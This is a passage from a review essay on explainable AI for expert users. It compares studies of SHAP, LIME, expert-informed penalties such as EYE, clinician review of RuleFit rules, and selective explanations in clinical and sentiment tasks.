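The grouped details appeared as a list, "water or mud", rather than under a new name such as "wet". This made them similar to the written-out concepts that Narayanan's workers processed faster than separate definitions. A SHAP chart could similarly list "pancreas or liver volume" on one line. That would save space without introducing another term, but it would not help a clinician who didn't know why either organ mattered.

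### Definitions that specialists wanted and steps they did not

A definition takes time to read, but an expert may find it worth the effort. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied explanations from a system that reasons about events such as illegal fishing. The system combines ship-tracking signals, patrol reports and background facts, and can record every step it takes to reach a conclusion. The researchers shortened this record by removing restated facts and trivial steps, then definitions of the rules, and then background facts.

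In one scenario, the system concludes that a ship called the Sea Witch is fishing illegally. The ship had no permission to transfer fish, a patrol had seen it close to a refrigerated cargo ship, and images showed turtles on board. Readers may not see how the turtles are relevant to fishing. A footnote in the longer version gives the rule that a vessel is fishing illegally if it moves a catch to another vessel without permission to transfer fish.

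Five specialists with a defence background, not all of whom worked on maritime matters, each compared six pairs of shorter and longer explanations. They mostly rated the longer ones a point or two higher on a seven-point scale. One specialist noticed that the system's definition of illegal fishing did not require any fish to be involved, and called the definition "not at all obvious and needed to make sense of the conclusion". Other added material was much less welcome. When the longer version was the complete record, another specialist objected that it "repeated several facts, or made only trivial inference steps".

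Illegal fishing is a familiar term with an unfamiliar meaning, and the definition connected the evidence to the conclusion. A list that only names the iliopsoas muscle adds an unfamiliar feature without connecting it to the conclusion. The specialists' comments therefore support explaining unfamiliar features, and do not show that experts accept them unexplained.

Five people are too few for reliable averages, but the researchers also analysed ratings from 111 crowdworkers, who judged both weather and maritime predictions. The table shows how strongly the crowdworkers agreed, on average, that each explanation was satisfying, on a scale from 1 to 7.

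| What the longer version added | Shorter version | Longer version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions of the rules | 4.90 | 6.23 | below 0.001 |
| Background facts, when neither version had definitions | 5.05 | 5.83 | below 0.001 |
| Background facts, when both versions had definitions | 5.77 | 5.71 | 0.51 |
| Restated facts and trivial steps | 5.57 | 5.14 | 0.67 |

Definitions made explanations clearly more satisfying, but restating facts did not. Background facts helped when they filled a gap, such as the humidity level behind a prediction of thunderstorm asthma, but not when they were obvious, such as 35 degrees being more than 25. The kind of material seems to matter more than the amount, though the effect sizes are not strictly comparable because each row comes from different scenarios.

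Blom and colleagues collected ratings and comments but did not measure mental effort. The specialists may have spent longer on the definitions they welcomed than on the repetition they disliked, so dislike is a poor measure of effort, particularly when an expert is bored rather than confused.

### Clinicians reading three kinds of explanation

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* reports timings for only two clinicians. The study had ten participants, five specialists in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine, who worked at the hospital in Pavia, Italy, that had treated the study's patients. Each judged ten real COVID-19 cases in which a model predicted either admission or care at home. The model used routine inputs such as age, blood tests, other illnesses and chest X-ray findings.

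The clinicians saw three explanations for every case. SHAP listed the features by importance. AraucanaXAI, which like LIME is based on how the model treats similar cases, showed a small decision tree for the patient. The third explanation came from a Bayesian network that made its own prediction, so the clinicians' ratings of it reflect a different model as well as a different format.

The clinicians rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on how intuitively understandable it was and how much it helped them make a proper decision (actionability). SHAP scored highest on both and the Bayesian network lowest. Explanations they found easier to understand also tended to seem more actionable, but this link was weak for AraucanaXAI among emergency doctors and less experienced clinicians.

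Infectious disease specialists chose SHAP as the most suitable method in 72% of their answers. Emergency doctors chose it in 44% and AraucanaXAI in 36%. One emergency doctor liked AraucanaXAI because its trees resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency staff use. No pair of clinicians who rated the same cases reached even moderate agreement on any method.

Two of the clinicians, one from each specialty, thought aloud as they worked. Both averaged 17 seconds on SHAP, 20 to 30 on the Bayesian network and more than 30 on AraucanaXAI. These times are an imperfect measure of effort. The clinicians often skipped the Bayesian network when they couldn't understand it, so a short time can mean either that an explanation was easy or that the reader gave up. Talking also took time, and comments on one explanation sometimes continued into the next.

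The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, although the researchers had chosen cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. The researchers said that the two clinicians who thought aloud generally spent enough time on the wrong predictions. Each of the two still agreed with nine out of ten predictions overall.

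The explanations can't be blamed for all of this, because the clinicians did not make their own decision first and nobody judged the cases without explanations. The researchers counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and the think-aloud interviews suggest that many of these cases were borderline. The researchers suspect that clinicians rely too much on SHAP because it is easy to use, and that the effort of reading a tree makes them more critical. They could not test this, because clinicians gave only one answer about the prediction, after seeing all three explanations.

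### Measuring effort in experts

Researchers have measured experts' effort as explanations grew, but have not isolated the effect of length. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 US clinicians, mostly radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images in five stages. They first worked alone, then with a suggested diagnosis, then with the probability of each diagnosis. In the fourth stage, the system also marked the suspected tumour, and in the fifth it showed which parts of the marked area had higher and lower confidence. The clinicians rated their mental demand and stress after each stage that used the system.

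Some of the added information raised participants' stress. But everyone went through the stages in the same order, with ten images in each, so tiredness could also have raised it. Practice could have made the task easier and hidden an increase in mental demand. Each stage also added a different kind of information, so the study cannot show that length itself was stressful.

Some experts complain about the length of explanations. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) studied people who plan nurses' shifts. Eleven participants found explanations useful, and the only objections, raised by three participants, were about too much information. One of the three said "Less is more" and preferred the version without explanations.

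An explanation can also save effort in other parts of a task. Clinicians reported less workload with the tool in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* than when they worked unaided. Their average score on NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire scored here from 0 to 100, fell from 51.5 to 45.7 for seven junior clinicians and from 44.4 to 38.4 for nine senior ones. Only the juniors' drop was statistically significant, though the two drops were almost the same size. The tool also gathered and organised the patient's data, which probably saved some of the work, so the lower workload cannot be credited to the explanations alone. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) also used NASA-TLX and found no significant difference in overall load between three explanation formats among 213 participants.

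The best evidence on conflict comes from eye tracking. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first with only a classifier's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with its explanation as well. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one point. More fixations can indicate uncertainty or more mental effort. The table gives the average number of fixations per lesion.

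| What the dermatologist saw | Agreed with the classifier | Disagreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists made five or six more fixations when they disagreed with the classifier, whether or not they saw an explanation. This was true both of the group tracked by webcam and of the group that wore a dedicated eye tracker. They also made two or three more fixations when explanations were added, but this is much weaker evidence of effort, because the explanations put more on the screen to look at and were always shown second.

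The link between fixations and disagreement is more convincing, but it doesn't prove that conflict caused dermatologists to look more. Harder lesions could lead to both more fixations and more disagreement. Difficulty probably explains only part of the gap, though, because lesions that divided the dermatologists attracted only slightly more fixations (a correlation of 0.14 when they saw only the diagnosis). Dermatologists may also have disagreed because they had looked more closely. The statistical test treated every lesion as independent, even though each dermatologist judged several, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

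Most importantly, the dermatologists were disagreeing with a diagnosis. A dermatologist can accept a diagnosis of melanoma but object that the explanation left out an irregular border, and the study did not count fixations separately for such cases. The explanations also used visual characteristics that dermatologists already know, so the extra fixations don't show whether unfamiliar terms take more effort.

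None of these studies measured how much effort experts spend on an unfamiliar feature. In the cachexia interviews, most clinicians could not use the organ measurements, but nobody recorded how long they tried. Time alone would be hard to interpret, since one clinician might puzzle over an iliopsoas measurement for a minute and another might ignore it at once. Researchers would also need to record whether clinicians looked at the feature and could say what it meant. To compare this effort with how much work an omission causes, they would have to include the time clinicians spent searching the patient's record for what the explanation had left out.

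## Building models and explanations around what experts already know

Developers could spare oncologists from puzzling over a measurement of the iliopsoas muscle by building the model only from features oncologists know, or by leaving the measurement off the screen. The two solutions could look identical to an oncologist, but only the first stops the measurement from affecting the prediction.

### A penalty on unfamiliar features

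When two features carry nearly the same information, ordinary training may select the one no doctor would have chosen. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Credible Models*, proposed a way to make linear models favor the familiar feature. These models multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, so the weights are the explanation. Experts first mark the features they believe matter for the outcome as "known", and the rest are "unknown".

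By their definition, a linear model is credible if it meets two conditions:

- Within each group of correlated features that helps to predict the outcome, the known features carry weight and few or none of the unknown ones do.
- The model predicts about as well as linear models trained in other standard ways.

A model can leave out a known feature that does not help its predictions without becoming less credible. This definition of credibility also does not require any doctor to believe the model.

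To get such a model, training minimises

prediction error + nλ × EYE

where n is the number of cases and λ sets how much the penalty counts. EYE stands for expert yielded estimates:

EYE = U + √(U² + K)

U is the sum of the absolute weights of the unknown features, and K is the sum of the squared weights of the known ones.

Each unit of weight on an unknown feature, including the first, adds between 1 and 2 units to the penalty, so an unknown feature gets no weight unless it improves the predictions by some minimum amount. A small weight on a known feature adds almost nothing, because the penalty squares it, which makes a small number smaller. A known feature can therefore stay in the model on weaker evidence.

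Suppose lactate is a known feature and a new blood marker is unknown, and the two always have the same value. The predictions then depend only on the sum of their weights. If that sum has to be 1, the penalty depends on how training divides it between the two features.

| Weight on lactate | Weight on new marker | EYE penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 + √(0 + 1) = 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 + √(0.01 + 0.81) ≈ 1.006 |
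| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 + √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 1.207 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + √(1 + 0) = 2 |

All four rows predict equally well, so training settles on the top one, which has the lowest penalty, and drops the new marker. If both features were known, an even split would have the lowest penalty (0.71, compared with 1 for using only one), and the model would keep both. If both were unknown, every split would have the same penalty, 2.

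The penalty for the second row is only about half a percent higher than for the first. If the new marker predicted even slightly better than lactate, the model could easily shift some weight to it. Wang and colleagues chose this mild preference to limit the harm when experts are wrong. The monotonicity constraint on the dementia rules, by contrast, blocked a condition no matter how strongly the data supported it.

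A simpler penalty, K/2 + U, favours lactate when the weights have to add up to 1 (a penalty of 0.5 against 1), but not when a stronger effect requires a total weight of 4. Putting all of that weight on lactate gives a penalty of 8, against 4 for the new marker. The penalty is lowest when lactate gets 1 and the new marker gets 3, so the model relies mostly on the unfamiliar feature. EYE avoids this because multiplying every weight by four also multiplies its penalty by four, which leaves the order of the rows unchanged.

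### Accuracy and overlap in two hospital datasets

Wang and colleagues tested the penalty on two clinical problems. The first was predicting which patients would catch *Clostridium difficile*, a serious gut infection, using data from 143,602 hospital stays. Infectious disease experts helped identify 264 of the 4,739 features as known risk factors. The second was predicting death in hospital for 4,000 intensive-care patients from 130 features. Sixteen of these counted as known: age and 15 features from an established severity score.

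The table reports accuracy as AUC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not (0.5 is guessing). Overlap is the average precision of the model's ranking of features, which is 1 if every known factor ranks above every other feature. LASSO is a standard penalty that treats all features alike, and weighted LASSO penalizes unknown features more heavily.

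| Training method | Infection, AUC | Infection, overlap | Death, AUC | Death, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE | 0.753 | 0.204 | 0.815 | 0.671 |
| Weighted LASSO | 0.764 | 0.033 | 0.810 | 0.300 |
| LASSO | 0.760 | 0.032 | 0.823 | 0.131 |
| Known features only | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 | 1 |
| EYE with a scrambled list of known features | 0.748 | 0.031 | 0.792 | 0.589 |

Compared with weighted LASSO, EYE raised the overlap about sixfold for infection and more than doubled it for death, with little or no loss of accuracy. For infection, ranking the features at random would give an overlap of about 0.06, so the ordinary methods ranked known risk factors no higher than chance would.

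The model restricted to known features predicted infection little better than chance. Most of what predicted infection was missing from the experts' list, so an explanation limited to that list would have left out most of the basis for the unrestricted model's predictions.

Scrambling the list hardly affected accuracy for infection, which supports the claim that bad advice does limited damage. On the intensive-care data, the overlap stayed high even with a scrambled list, so a high overlap there is weak evidence that the experts' knowledge shaped the model. Wang and colleagues suspect the overlap stayed high because the known and unknown features were strongly correlated.

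The simulations also included experts who were wrong, but only in cases where a whole group of correlated features was irrelevant. When a group mattered and contained known features, those features were always the ones that affected the outcome. The simulations never included a new marker that was the real cause and a familiar test that merely rose along with it. If the two were so closely correlated that the data could barely distinguish them, EYE could drop the new marker, and a doctor reading the model would not see it. No clinicians rated any of these models, so the claim that credible models are easier to adopt remains untested here.

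### Clinicians ranking the rules a model learned

EYE penalizes a known feature equally whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk, so it would not have caught the faults that annoyed the neurologists, who saw familiar tests counting in the wrong direction. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) asked clinicians about direction as well.

Researchers used a program called RuleFit to learn 126 rules for predicting death in hospital from 24,508 intensive-care cases at a Boston hospital. Each rule picks out a group of patients, for example those under 74 with a low score on a coma scale. Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco saw the typical values for each group beside those for all patients, but not how many patients in the group had died. They rated how belonging to the group would affect the risk of death, on a five-point scale from "highly decrease"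 to "highly increase". Judging all 126 rules took them 41 minutes on average.

Gennatas and colleagues then ranked the rules twice, from lowest risk to highest, once by the clinicians' average rating and once by the observed death rate:

disagreement = rank by death rate − rank by clinicians

A group ranked 31st by death rate and 80th by the clinicians would score −49, which means the clinicians thought it much more dangerous than its death rate indicated. These two ranks are invented, but the most extreme rule in that direction did score −49. The rankings mostly agreed, and mortality rose steadily from the 20% of rules that clinicians thought safest to the 20% they thought most dangerous. Gennatas and colleagues looked for the reasons behind the largest disagreements.

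| Patients in the group | Clinicians' estimate of risk | Likely reason for the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Very low coma scores | Higher than the data | A fault in the data |
| High blood oxygen relative to the oxygen supplied | Lower than the data | A fault in the data |
| Over 80, otherwise fairly stable | Higher than the data | Clinicians overestimated the effect of age |
| High urea or bilirubin | Lower than the data | Clinicians underestimated these blood markers |

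A very low coma score normally means that a patient barely responds. But in this database, patients with a breathing tube also had the lowest score, because staff could not assess their responses. Among patients with low scores and no tube, 28% died, compared with 19% of patients with a tube. The database's maintainers confirmed the miscoding, which researchers had largely ignored.

The oxygen measurement was more misleading. It was missing for 54% of patients, most of whom had no breathing tube. Filling the gaps with the average, as is usual, gave them all a value of about 333. Two of the disputed rules applied only to values above 337 and 342, so they excluded every patient with a filled-in value. Most of the remaining patients had a breathing tube and a higher risk of death, so in these rules a high value, normally a sign of healthy lungs, became a sign of being on a ventilator.

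A list of features would not have revealed this, because the oxygen measurement was the most important feature both in a model of the patients' deaths and in a model of the clinicians' own ratings. A clinician would have expected to see it at the top of a SHAP chart, but would have rejected the reason the model used it.

The clinicians seem to have been wrong about urea and bilirubin, since other research also links both to mortality. It is less clear that they were wrong about age, because hospitals may send only their fitter patients over 80 to intensive care, which would make age look less dangerous than it is.

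### What penalising disagreement can throw away

Gennatas and colleagues then built models that gave disputed rules less influence or dropped them altogether. In one version, the penalty on a rule grows with

|disagreement| / spread of the clinicians' ratings

so a dispute counts for less when the clinicians also disagreed among themselves. Dropping disputed rules made predictions worse for patients from the original dataset. It made them better after the database had been rebuilt with different values for some measurements, and for new patients treated in later years. Keeping only the 53 rules with the closest agreement went too far and reduced accuracy again.

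This pattern makes sense if some disputed rules depended on quirks of the original data. It also means that developers could miss the benefit if they tune the penalty on cases from the same source as the training data, because the tuning will tend to set the penalty to zero. Gennatas and colleagues therefore recommend tuning on separate data, ideally from another hospital, although all of their own data came from one hospital.

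The penalty applies whenever the model and the experts disagree, regardless of which is right. The rules about urea, bilirubin and patients over 80 were among the most disputed, so they would be among the first removed, along with the rules that depended on miscoded data. Investigating each dispute can preserve a correction that an automatic penalty would discard.

Two later studies applied the method to new problems. In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) asked 25 doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists to judge 46 rules about when a child in intensive care can safely come off a ventilator. At the hospital that supplied the training data, AUC was 0.814 with the clinicians' input and 0.817 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. At a second hospital, it was 0.799 with their input and 0.791 without.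 That gain was statistically significant but tiny, and it probably overstates the method's benefit because it came from the best of several versions.

The clinicians in this study correctly doubted the training data on one disputed rule. None of the children the rule described in that data came off the ventilator successfully, but the clinicians ranked it among the most promising of the 46 rules. The children had been on the ventilator for only 12 hours and were lightly sedated. In new data from the same hospital, 20% of such cases succeeded, and at the second hospital 40% did.

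In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026; not the team behind EYE) had clinicians review 389 rules for an intensive-care alarm. After the review and retraining, 180 remained. The alarm's F1, which here combines how many emergencies it caught with how many of its alerts were right, rose from 0.52 to 0.56 at the original hospital. On outside data it reached 0.53, compared with 0.46 to 0.48 for the better-tuned versions of the original model. The outside comparison did not include the 389 unreviewed rules, so part of that advantage may come from the earlier pruning rather than the clinicians' review.

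### Greying out words that readers find irrelevant

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, changed how a model's explanation was displayed without changing the model itself. The model judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and LIME highlighted the ten words that mattered most. A second, much simpler model learned from people's feedback which words they would consider relevant. If it predicted that someone would find a highlighted word irrelevant, the display turned that word grey.

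In the first experiment, 118 lay people each judged 20 reviews with the model's help. The researchers chose the reviews so that the model was wrong about half of them. One group saw ordinary highlights. Two other groups first gave feedback on ten reviews, either by writing down important words or by agreeing or disagreeing with the model's highlights, and then saw explanations tailored to their feedback.

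Tailoring had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.09), on how often people agreed with the model (p = 0.06) or on how often they agreed when it was wrong (p = 0.06). People in the tailored groups found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better, but also found the task more mentally demanding, probably because giving feedback was extra work.

The filter also made mistakes. People who wrote down words named only 11 different ones on average, nearly all of them positive, and their filters often greyed out "best" and "like". People who reacted to highlights approved about 52 words, but "not" and "bad" were still among the words their filters greyed out most often. A filter trained on the few features someone remembers to mention can therefore hide others they would want to see.

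The second experiment used the majority view of the people who had reacted to highlights in the first, so its 161 participants did not have to give feedback. Some participants saw the same 20 reviews as before, and others saw randomly chosen ones. The table shows the results for the random reviews, where all the differences were statistically significant.

| Measure | Ordinary highlights | Irrelevant words greyed out |
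|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreement with the model | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |

The figures imply that agreement with correct predictions rose only from about 94% to 95%, so nearly all the improvement came from rejecting wrong predictions. If people reacted the same way when the model was right 85% of the time, its normal rate, their accuracy would rise by about three points instead of seven.

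Greying probably helped because the model's mistakes often depended on words such as "this", which no reader would take as a sign of a bad review. When the model was wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the right answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. But the benefit seems to depend on which cases people see, since on the original 20 reviews greying again brought no significant improvement and the results were slightly worse.

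Everyone in these experiments could read a film review, so they knew what should matter in one. But a filter built from the preferences of oncologists who don't know how the iliopsoas muscle relates to cachexia would grey out the muscle whether it was a real early sign or a spurious pattern in the data.

### Hiding a reason or removing it

The greyed words stayed on the screen, so participants could still see that the model had used "this", while the grey indicated that people like themselves would not have. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai's team suggests that this contrast may have helped people notice errors. The team also describes a version that hides the words completely, but acknowledges that hiding them loses information about how the model works. Neither experiment tested that version, so the improvement supports marking doubtful features but doesn't show whether removing them would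 help.

In the invented deterioration case, the model relied partly on whether the patient had been transferred from another hospital. A designer who knows that clinicians object to this feature has several options.

| What the designer does | Does transfer affect the prediction? | Does the clinician see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the full explanation | Yes | Yes |
| Greys out transfer | Yes | Yes, marked as doubtful |
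| Hides transfer | Yes | No |
| Retrains the model to favour known features | Less, or not at all | Only if the model still uses it |

If an explanation hides transfer while the model still uses it, transfer becomes a missed feature by the standard of faithfulness, and clinicians have no way to notice. If the hospital later accepts transfers of healthier patients, the predictions will go wrong while the explanations still list sensible reasons. Similarly, a filter that kept only the lungs in the heatmaps of Jabbour and colleagues would have removed the highlighted bones that revealed the model's bias. Few clinicians seem to have used that clue, but anyone checking the model before its release would need it.

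In terms of the earlier cost rule, a filter that hides unfamiliar features sets the penalty for a wrong addition so high that the explanation leaves out even those the model certainly used. EYE also penalizes unfamiliar features, but it does so during training, so a feature with strong enough support in the data stays in both the model and the explanation.

Retraining keeps an explanation faithful only if people can read the model directly, as they can with linear weights or short rules. A neural network would still need a method such as SHAP or LIME, which has its own errors. A retrained model can also rely on a familiar feature whose values don't mean what experts assume. The EYE experiment used intensive-care patients from the same family of databases in which Gennatas and colleagues found the miscoded coma scores, and the severity score that supplied the known features includes the coma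 scale. EYE could therefore have favoured a coma score that partly recorded who had a breathing tube. An explanation of that model would list a feature every intensive-care doctor expects and describe the weights correctly, but the doctor would still misunderstand what the score meant.
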